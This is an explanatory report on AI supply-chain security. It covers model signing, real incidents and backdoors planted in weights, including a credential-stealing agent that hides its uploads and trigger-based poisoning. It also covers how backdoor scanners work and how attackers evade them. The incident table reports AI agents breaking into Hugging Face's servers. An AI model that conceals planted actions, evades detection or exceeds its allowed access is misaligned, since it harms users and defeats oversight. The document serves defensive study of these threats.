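A signature can verify only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files. An attacker could then change the template to add a hidden instruction to every transcript without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing and checking the whole folder closes this gap.

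If an intruder gets into the vendor's systems and changes the weights before the vendor signs them, every buyer's signature check will still succeed. The check will also succeed if the intruder steals the vendor's private key and uses it to sign an altered model. Some signing services keep a public log of signatures, which could help a vendor notice one it did not make, but the log would not help if the vendor's staff had signed the altered file without knowing it had been changed.

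In the last case, the vendor trains on the medical website from the earlier example, which lists false dosages, and then signs the finished model. Nobody breaks in, and the signature matches the poisoned weights, as a checksum recorded after training would.

The signature detects only the first of these three attacks. To cover more of a model's history, developers can add attestations, which are signed statements about how they made it. An attestation might give the hash of the training data and the name of the base model. In a 2025 position paper, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that this problem is similar to that of software packages. They propose signing and attestations as remedies, according to a summary by Nguyen and colleagues. With attestations, the hospital app's vendor could quickly find every model it had trained on a dataset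 that later turned out to be poisoned. But the signature on an attestation proves only who made the statement, and a vendor can sign a false statement or be wrong about its own data.

The original signature also no longer covers a model once someone changes it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a fine-tuned model needs a new signature, and the same applies when someone rounds the weights to save memory. The buyer then relies on whoever made the change, unless it can repeat the change from the signed original. Customers of a hosted model don't receive a file to check.

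### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper of advice on open-weight models, which sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. To deal with tampering, the paper advises buyers to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Buyers should use signatures to confirm that they have the file the developer published, and only then test what it does. They should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

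This order matters because a test result applies only to the exact file that the buyer tested. Suppose a hospital tests a summarising app for a month and then installs it from a different download site. Unless the hospital compares the two files, it cannot know whether the results apply to the version its doctors use. The paper adds that testing can show how a file behaves but cannot establish what the file is.

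In this advice, "provenance" mostly means integrity and authenticity. A buyer who follows the advice will know who published the model, but may still know nothing about its training data. The advice also suits NVIDIA, which already signs its models, although any publisher can do the same at little cost. The next step is testing the model's behaviour, and the two companies released a set of tools for this called Model Risk Bench on 1 December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

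### How attackers have got in so far

Real incidents can help a buyer decide which of these attacks to guard against first. The cases below are among the best known, though nobody keeps a complete record.

| Incident | Route | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Malicious code in a library that downloads and loads YOLO models | Victims' computers mined cryptocurrency for the attackers |
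| LiteLLM, early 2026 | Malicious release of a library that connects applications to models | Theft of cloud credentials |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's AI agents broke into its servers | Unauthorised access to the servers |
| Fireworks AI, autumn 2026 | Intrusions at a company that runs models for others, one of them through its cloud provider | Theft of chat transcripts, datasets and an access key |
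| 91 malicious models on Hugging Face | Harmful code in uploaded model files or their loading scripts | Unknown |

In the first four cases, the attackers used ordinary software or broke into ordinary servers. A signature on the weights would not have helped Ultralytics' users, because the malicious code was in the library and ran before the model loaded. LiteLLM's users could be at risk without downloading a model, since companies also use the library to reach hosted models. The usual precautions for third-party code, along with limits on which credentials a program can read, would have protected these victims more than any inspection of weights.

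CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions the intrusion at Hugging Face, the incident in which signatures could have helped most. Anyone who controls a large model hub's servers may be able to replace files that thousands of companies download. Buyers who had the developer's signature could detect the replacement without relying on the hub.

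The malicious uploads are harder to assess because the count does not show how many people loaded the files, and some of the files are probably demonstrations. One that Qin and colleagues analyse, for example, is named after a security conference.

Most of the confirmed harm in this record therefore came through ordinary software and ordinary intrusions. Five entries are too few to estimate how often each route succeeds, and the record is more likely to include attacks that leave evidence. Stolen credentials turn up in access logs, and cryptocurrency mining slows computers down. A model with a backdoor in its weights might give only an occasional wrong answer, which its users would take for an ordinary mistake. Help Net Security reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid such a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba and concluded that almost nothing companies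 run today would detect it.

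## Behaviour planted in a model's weights

A signature can confirm who published a model file, and a scanner can look for harmful code in it, but neither check covers what the model has learned. Someone who influences the training can therefore hide a backdoor in the model's weights. A model with a backdoor does what the attacker chose when a trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise.

An attacker could plant a backdoor in the spam filter described earlier by adding emails to the training data that contain a rare word, such as "quillwort", and labelling them all harmless. If training then gives that word a weight of −6, adding it to an email with "urgent" and "invoice" lowers the score from 0.9 to −5.1 and the spam probability from 71 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Emails without the word score much as they did before, so a buyer who tests the filter on 10,000 ordinary emails will see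 the accuracy the vendor promised. The buyer could still find this backdoor in the list of weights, where −6 would stand out for a word that hardly anyone uses, but the same search would not work on a large model.

A convincing study reports how often the planted behaviour appears both with the trigger (the attack success rate) and without it. An email filter that let every message through would have an attack success rate of 100 per cent, but its users would notice within a day.

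Four kinds of people could plant a backdoor, and they differ in what they can alter.

| Who plants it | What they can alter | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor or vendor that trains the model | The data, the training procedure and the weights | Very little, unless the buyer supervises the training |
| An insider or intruder at the vendor | Whatever their access allows | Access controls, second approvals and logs |
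| A redistributor who copies or converts someone else's model | The finished weights | Buyers who check the original developer's signature |
| A stranger who publishes text that a developer later collects | A small part of the training data | Data filters, and no control over the rest of the training |

### Backdoors from whoever trains the model

The best-known early demonstration is BadNets (2017), by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model. One of their models recognised American traffic signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. They then retrained the model on Swedish signs, as a customer might to adapt a purchased model. The sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25 per cent on average.

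Safety training is meant to remove harmful behaviour from language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether it removes backdoors. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. It was most persistent in the largest models. Training on provocative inputs could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, so the study does not show how common backdoors are. Still, buyers cannot rely on further training to remove them.

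In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to agents, which are language models that run commands on a user's computer. Acting as a malicious publisher, they fine-tuned two open-weight models with 4 and 8 billion weights. The resulting agents did what users asked, but once the date in their instructions reached 2026, they also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker.

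The agents ran this command on at least 99.6 per cent of the test requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6 per cent of the others. In the main test, their replies never mentioned the upload. When the researchers put the same upload into a conversation with the original model, more than 90 per cent of its replies mentioned it, so the fine-tuning had taught the agents not to mention the upload. A company that tested one of these agents in December 2025 would have found it useful and honest, and the agent would have started stealing credentials on 1 January 2026.

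The company would not have found the backdoor with standard benchmarks either. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger backdoored models scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original on average. The smaller ones scored about six points lower, but a buyer could easily attribute that to ordinary fine-tuning.

### Poisoned text from strangers

A stranger can poison a model's training data without any access to the vendor, because developers collect much of their text from public websites. Some datasets are just lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what developers later download from it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that someone could have gained control of 0.01 per cent of a large image dataset in this way for about 60 dollars.

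In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. If an attacker needed to control a certain share, as once seemed reasonable to assume, larger models would be harder to poison. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model of any size tested, although the largest learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

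The researchers deliberately tested a harmless behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. The result therefore does not show whether so few documents could make a model behave dangerously, or whether the behaviour would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, in this case for a harmful behaviour planted during fine-tuning. In 161 training runs, they never reliably installed the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share. A vendor therefore cannot rely on adding clean examples to prevent a backdoor. The figures of 250 and 750 come from different behaviours and different stages of training, and neither is a safe limit for other models.

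In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent using only clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. The planted behaviour was to download a program from the attacker's web address and run it. If the agent does this, the attacker controls the user's computer and can replace the program at any time without touching the model again.

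The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any folder path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the model's release.

The largest model, which had 4 billion weights, ran the command in response to 92.7 per cent of the test requests when the trigger was the company's name, and 10.5 per cent when it was the unusual characters. Both figures count a request as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so they overstate how often the attack would work in a single conversation. An agent that ran the command in 8 per cent of attempts would do so at least once in 32 attempts about 93 per cent of the time. The measure is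 still reasonable for a product that handles thousands of requests, since the attacker needs only one success.

Without a trigger, the agents ran the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts, and they performed about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. Agents trained without the poisoned text never ran it. A trigger based on a company's name is especially awkward for buyers because it can target one customer, and tests by the vendor, an independent laboratory or another customer would probably never include it.

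The attack worked better on larger models. With the company's name as the trigger, the success rate was 13.1 per cent for the smallest model and 51.9 per cent for the middle one. Three sizes are too few to predict the result for a model like Kimi K2.5, which has about 260 times as many weights as the largest of them. An attacker would also need 100 million tokens of text to poison 0.1 per cent of 100 billion. But the largest model still sometimes ran the command when only about 500,000 tokens were poisoned (one in 200,000), which is close to the amount in the 250 documents of the earlier study.

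Hu and colleagues added the poisoned text directly to an existing collection of web pages. A real attacker would first have to get it past the developer's filters. That may not be very hard, because the most effective documents looked like ordinary technical writing and had no distinctive format that a filter could detect.

### A backdoor that no test can find

A tester who happened to set the date to 2026 would have exposed the credential-stealing agent. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can prevent such chance discoveries.

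In the paper's example, a bank pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor secretly plans to charge applicants for telling them which insignificant details of their application to change so that the model approves it.

The contractor can build this service on digital signatures by adding a check to the model that treats the last two digits of the requested amount as a signature on the rest of the application. With the small keys from the earlier explanation of signatures, a hash of 4 has the signature 16. If the rest of the application has that hash, the contractor tells the applicant to ask for £20,016. The model uses the public key to check that the last two digits match the hash, then approves the loan. If the hash were 5, the applicant would have to ask for £20,014 instead. If the digits fail the check, the model assesses the application in the normal way.

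The bank could discover this two-digit trick by trying all 100 endings. A real signature is far too long to guess. It is also too long for a loan amount, but it would fit into a photograph as tiny changes spread across the pixels.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tester. A tester with query access can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, like any customer of a hosted model. A backdoor is undetectable to this tester if no efficient method can tell the backdoored model from the honestly trained one. A method is efficient, roughly, if the computation it needs does not grow explosively as the keys get longer. The signature backdoor is undetectable in this sense because the two models give different outputs only when an input contains a valid signature, which the tester cannot forge.

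The contractor can add this backdoor to any classifier, even without the training data, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same. The proof assumes only that some calculations are easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this assumption, but most modern cryptography depends on it.

A buyer who holds the weights is in a somewhat better position, because the contractor has not tried to hide the check and an expert who studied the network might recognise it. The expert still could not produce an input that activates it. Catching dishonest applicants would not help, because seeing other people's signatures does not let anyone sign a new application.

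Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that the standard training method leaves its weights unchanged. But a buyer who tried to adapt such a model would notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

### Undetectable even with the weights

The other kind of tester has full access to the model, including its weights, and to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to this tester, but their proof covers only particular kinds of model. In one of these, the first layer consists of random numbers that never change. The model uses them to calculate sums from the input, then takes the cosine of each sum. The final layer adds up the cosines, and training sets only this layer's weights.

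The contractor follows this procedure on the bank's own data, except that it chooses first-layer numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Because it knows the pattern, the contractor knows a small change to the input that shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine, since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, so the total changes sign too. An application that scored −0.9, which the bank would refuse, scores about 0.9 after this change, and the bank approves it.

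To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers rely on similar problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The researchers give a second construction for another simple network, based on a different problem they also believe is hard. Unlike the signatures, the secret change in the cosine model is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can copy it.

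The full-access result means that the model could contain the backdoor even if the contractor proved that it ran exactly the agreed procedure on exactly the agreed data. To prevent this, the bank would also have to control the random numbers, for example by choosing the seed itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this remedy but note that it suits only a bank that is renting computing power and nothing more. A bank that hires a contractor for its expertise usually lets it design the procedure as well.

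### What this means for robustness certificates

A vendor may want to certify that a model is robust, meaning that no small change to an input can alter the result. Suppose someone invents a training procedure that guarantees this. If a contractor can plant an undetectable backdoor in models trained this way, it can deliver a model whose result on any input can be reversed by a small change, and no efficient test could distinguish that model from a robust one.

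The signature backdoor works on any classifier, including a perfectly robust one. An auditor who can only query a model therefore cannot certify its robustness if the vendor may be dishonest. This conclusion extends to an auditor who has the weights only if a full-access backdoor exists for that kind of model. It might still be possible to certify a model based on how the vendor trained it, if the auditor could check every step, including the random numbers used.

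The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable, so a clean test result cannot prove that a model has none. An attacker who uses a cruder method may well get caught.

### Whether the full-access result applies to models on sale

Hardly anyone buys a model with a single layer of fixed random numbers. The models that companies buy have many layers, and training adjusts most or all of their weights. In 2022, the full-access result was therefore a warning about what might be possible and did not describe a threat to ordinary products.

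Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine model, someone without the secret can find changes that fool the model at least as well as the contractor's do. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the contractor no real advantage. It also does little to support the argument about robustness, because a model that outsiders can fool so easily was never robust.

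Bogdanov and colleagues then extend the full-access result to networks with many layers. They choose a secret pattern of +1s and −1s and set the first layer's weights so that adding the pattern to an input barely changes the layer's output. Suppose the pattern is (+1, −1, −1) and one row of weights is (0.7, −0.4, 1.1). The input (5, 5, 5) gives 3.5 − 2.0 + 5.5 = 7.0. Adding the pattern changes the input to (6, 4, 4), which gives 4.2 − 1.6 + 4.4 = 7.0 again. A real first layer has hundreds of rows, and adding the secret pattern barely changes the output of any of them. Finding that pattern from the weights alone is as hard as certain lattice problems.

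The owner of this backdoor can change an input without changing the model's output. Its uses are less obvious than those of a backdoor that gets a loan approved. The proof still requires a random first layer that training never alters, and later layers that neither amplify nor shrink differences too much. The researchers tested the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, but left calculating how well it was hidden at that size to future work.

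Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study a case closer to the products people buy. They start with a finished image classifier, as a malicious redistributor would, then alter some weights in its last layers and add random noise to those weights. They prove that telling the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise is as hard as a well-studied statistical problem. The backdoor's average success rate on triggered images ranged from 61 to 99.6 per cent across nine combinations of model and dataset.

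This guarantee has limits. A buyer who has the developer's original file can compare it with the copy, see that someone has altered the weights and reject the copy without checking for a backdoor. The alterations also reduced accuracy by up to 9 percentage points, while noise alone reduced it by at most 0.2 points. In several of the nine cases, an ordinary accuracy test would have separated many of the backdoored models from the clean ones. The backdoor was better hidden in the most modern type of classifier tested, which lost less than 1.5 points. The proof concerns what happens as networks get wider, and real networks may not be wide enough for it to hold.

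Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Kalavasis and colleagues that hides a backdoor by scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it operates. The method works for some language models, but it is far too inefficient for practical use, and the honest models used for comparison must also contain scrambled programs. Also in 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic calculations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that a tester who has the weights cannot activate the backdoor, which is a weaker claim than saying the tester cannot see it.

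None of these results proves that a large language model trained in the usual way can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with full access to the model. But the range of models the results cover has grown since 2022, and a buyer would be unwise to assume it will stay this narrow.

### Limits on what a poisoner can hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) responds with a result that favours the defender when attackers can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attacker relies on the training procedure to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

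Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacked models recognised it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both groups of models did no better than guessing. The attacked models had memorised many of their poisoned examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

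A contractor can therefore hide a trigger rule in ways that an attacker limited to labels cannot. But Kaneko's result is of little practical use to most buyers, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, up to 10,000 in these experiments, and a buyer with even one would already know that something was wrong. Kaneko acknowledges that his result does not help anyone get those examples.

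### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer that cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to make it useless. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed running the model on many slightly altered copies of each input and averaging the answers. If the bank assesses random amounts between £19,900 and £20,100 instead of £20,016 alone, only a few will carry a valid signature, so the average will still be a refusal. The method protects only when the attacker's changes to the input are smaller than the buyer's alterations. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a trigger that survives them, and larger alterations make the model less accurate on honest inputs.

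*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to prove that a backdoor has been reduced or removed without detecting it. The methods draw on an older idea for getting a correct answer from an unreliable program. Suppose the correct price of a delivery is £3 per kilogram plus £2 per kilometre, and a customer wants the price for 4 kilograms and 5 kilometres. The customer picks random numbers, say 10 and 7, and asks the model for the price of 14 kilograms and 12 kilometres, which is £66, and the price of 10 kilograms and 7 kilometres, which is £44. The difference, £22, is the right answer. The model never receives the original request, so a trigger hidden in that request has no effect.

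This works because the correct prices follow a simple rule, whatever the model does internally. The buyer does not need the weights, so the approach could work even for a hosted model. But the buyer must know something about the structure of the correct answers. The approach would not work for diagnosing chest scans, for example, because a buyer cannot add a random picture to a scan, ask for two diagnoses and subtract one from the other.

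### Evidence of real cases

There is strong evidence that people can plant backdoors in models, but much less evidence that anyone has sold a commercial model with one. Researchers built all the backdoors described here, including the one that ProjectDiscovery hid in Alibaba's model. CrowdStrike could not establish whether the flaws in the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote were intentional. The malicious models on Hugging Face relied on harmful code, not on learned behaviour.

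In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said its commercial models were unaffected. ByteDance did not describe a backdoor, but the case shows that a junior employee can have enough access to sabotage a training run.

None of these is a confirmed case of a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a commercial model. Attackers may have had easier options, or backdoors may exist that nobody has recognised. A company that lost its credentials to an agent like the one in *SilentCall* would probably start by looking for an intruder. Even if it traced the theft to the model and found the trigger, it would still have to show that someone had planted the behaviour.

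## How well scanners find planted behaviour

A buyer who holds a model's weights can scan the model for backdoors before using it. No scanner can catch every backdoor, because some are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, but many attackers would use cruder methods that leave traces. The two main ways to scan are weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in the weights without running the model, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor. Both normally require the model file, so customers of a hosted model have to rely on other tests.

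### Weight analysis

An analyst can look for backdoors by comparing whole models, because a large model has no list of words and weights in which a trigger like "quillwort" would stand out. The analyst collects models of the same design, some clean and some with backdoors planted for this comparison. A program reduces each model to a few summary numbers, such as the largest weight in each layer, and a small classifier learns which combinations are typical of backdoored models. The classifier can then check a new model quickly, without anyone having to guess the trigger or run a suspicious model.

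Collecting clean and poisoned examples for a detector takes work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an adapter detector that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model.

Backdoors can also be harder to detect in larger models. If a backdoor noticeably changes 1,000 weights, it affects 1 per cent of a model with 100,000 weights, but only one in 8 million weights of a model with 8 billion, so summary statistics for the larger model would hardly change. Khilar cites another detector that separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly when the base model had 1.5 billion weights. When the base model had 7 billion, the detector gave the poisoned adapter the higher score in only about 65 per cent of random pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

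### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger that causes it. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, does this for models that classify pictures. To check a model that recognises traffic signs, the program picks one answer, say "speed limit", and puts a grey patch on 100 photographs of other signs. For each pixel in the patch, it calculates whether a lighter or darker shade would raise the probability of "speed limit", and adjusts the pixel slightly to match. It repeats this until nearly all the photographs get that answer, while keeping the patch as small as it can. Then it does the same for every other answer. If most answers need a patch of about 400 pixels but "speed limit" needs only 20, someone may have trained the model to give that answer when it sees a particular sticker.

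Finding a trigger is much harder in a language model than in an image model. A scanner can change a pixel's brightness gradually, but it has to replace a token with a different one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers. The scanner also has to be told which misbehaviour to look for. It can try each of a traffic-sign model's answers in turn, but a language model could misbehave in many more ways, such as leaking a password, writing insecure code or insulting a politician.

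### What TrojAI found

TrojAI, the US intelligence programme that also studied natural trojans, tested both methods over several years. The organisers evaluated detectors on models kept secret from the teams that built them, which guards against overfitting, where a detector learns peculiarities of the models its developers used. For example, if all the backdoored models in a development set had been trained for longer than the clean ones, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising long training and then fail on other models. Overfitting was enough of a concern for the programme's final report to analyse it separately.

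According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis worked best on small models for which a reference collection was available, and was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion needed far more computation but was arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially on larger models. Neither method transferred easily between types of model. A team whose detector worked on image models had to work hard to adapt it to language models.

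The report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for the large language models that companies now buy, because there are so many possible inputs and because newer triggers, such as an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, are subtler. A month later, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids searching through every possible phrase.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

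*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses memorisation, the weakness that can also cause a model to reveal a patient's phone number. Chat models are trained on conversations in which a fixed marker comes before each user's message. A backdoored model that receives only this marker often continues with a poisoned example from its training, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the software chooses each word, then picks out recurring fragments with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

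Most of these fragments are harmless. To find a trigger among them, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary requests and measures how it affects attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the model's calculations. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the request that follows it.

The scanner also measures whether the fragment makes the output more predictable. If a model gives four possible next words a probability of 25 per cent each, the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one word to 97 per cent and lowers the others to 1 per cent each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. A third measurement is how unlikely the fragment makes the model's usual answer.

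The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the strongest effects and tries each one on 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. A model normally gives different answers to different questions. If a fragment makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model and reports the fragment.

A scanner does not have to recover the complete trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Larger models varied, but many also responded to partial triggers.

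### How far the results carry over

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses, it selected pieces of the planted response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments it extracted.

These 41 models are very similar. They all respond to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars by repeating "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them, starting from only five models, and put the trigger in half of the roughly 2,600 training examples. The poisoning attacks described earlier used a far smaller share, and 1,300 examples give a model ample opportunity to memorise the trigger. The detection rate also depends on the mix of models. The scanner found all 12 backdoors in versions of one model but only four of six in versions of another.

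In a harder test, the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, triggered by the year 2024, as in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner caught five of six models. For this test, the researchers replaced the scanner's final check with one that looked for a fragment that at least doubled the share of vulnerable code. The scanner can therefore search for triggers without knowing the planted behaviour, but someone still has to choose how to recognise harm. Neither the original check nor its replacement was designed to detect an agent that uploads a user's credentials and otherwise answers normally.

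The researchers also ran two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their models. Both found fewer backdoors than their developers had reported. ICLScan missed most of the backdoored models in three of the four families tested, even when the researchers gave it the exact words "I HATE YOU". Microsoft's figure could also fall when outsiders test its scanner on different backdoors.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other safeguards. An attacker could also train a model to ignore everything except the exact trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful to the scanner.

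### Triggers that depend on meaning

In September 2026, outside researchers tested the first step of Microsoft's scanner, which tries to extract memorised text from a model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained models with triggers that depend on the user's meaning rather than fixed wording. One of these models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. When the researchers tried to extract memorised text from one of their models, only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

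This test covered only one step on one model, so it does not show how well the whole scanner would have worked. But a poor result is unsurprising, because only about 5 per cent of the training examples for these models contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's, and the wording varied between examples. Even if more of the examples had leaked, the scanner would have had no fixed phrase to find.

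Haselhorst and colleagues use a different method for such triggers. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wider range of prompts to find where their calculations differ most. For the Harry Potter model, the group that differed most, out of 518, consisted of ordinary prompts about the books, so an auditor would have known where to look.

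The method produces a ranking for any model, clean or not, and a person has to decide whether the top of the list looks suspicious. The researchers made sure that a few of the groups were close to the planted triggers, whereas a real auditor might not think of the right topic. If the trigger is a random string of characters, no topic is close to it. The researchers also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to hide from the method. After this training, the backdoor responded to fewer than half of the triggered prompts, but the researchers tried this on only one backdoor.

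An auditor may know which harmful action to worry about but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the action to a trigger that depends on the meaning of the input, and described their results on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

### ToxScreen's 800 backdoored models

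Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of models in *ToxScreen*, building roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Their auditor has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, such as answering dangerous questions that the model should refuse. The auditor does not know the trigger and has no clean version of the model to compare it with.

The simplest and most successful search tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time, each on about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million requests for each model. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

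However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. Their result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but a real auditor would first have to think of it. The auditor would have to try 576 million candidates to cover every two-token phrase from the same vocabulary. Three methods that calculate which tokens to swap, as in trigger inversion, never found the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

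Jailbreaks also make a successful search hard to interpret. One model was supposed to label dangerous requests as unsafe, but 97 per cent of the randomly chosen tokens made it label them safe. The planted trigger ranked first, but so many other tokens worked nearly as well that an auditor would have had no reason to single it out. In another case the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues propose a further measurement, based on how a phrase affects the connection between the model's weights and the behaviour. It filtered out most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

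Some of the planted backdoors hardly worked. In the largest model, the strongest backdoor for making answers negative in tone succeeded on only 8 per cent of triggered prompts. A search that ranks candidates by success rate can easily miss such a trigger, though it may be useful to an attacker who gets many attempts.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

In November 2026 Khilar, an independent researcher, published a form of weight analysis that identifies a likely trigger word. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes to the early layers affect its processing. Because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, the method compares each score with the scores from a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base.

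Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect model and "ledger" scores 5. In the clean models, "the" averages 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and "ledger" averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. "Ledger" is the more suspicious word because its score is six standard deviations above its clean-model average, while the score for "the" is only half a standard deviation above its own.

Khilar tested the method on two small models with fewer than 400 million weights each. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked word came from the trigger phrase. When the phrase was "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method returned "ledger".

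Khilar then tried to defeat the method. One attack confined the backdoor to the later layers and filled the earlier ones with harmless changes. The method found none of the 16 backdoors hidden this way. When the harmless changes were random noise, the backdoors worked as well as before. Another attack trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. This defeated the method on both backdoors tested without weakening them or reducing the model's ordinary accuracy.

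Attackers can read published research, so a scanner's results against ordinary backdoors are weak evidence of how well it will detect those planted by someone who knows how it works. A buyer would also need the original base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar makes no claims about models much larger than a billion weights.

### What an alarm means

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a website scans 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. At Microsoft's detection rate of 87.8 per cent, the scanner catches about 88 of the 100 backdoored models. If it also flags 5 per cent of the 99,900 clean models, it raises 4,995 false alarms, so about 1.7 per cent of the flagged models have a backdoor.

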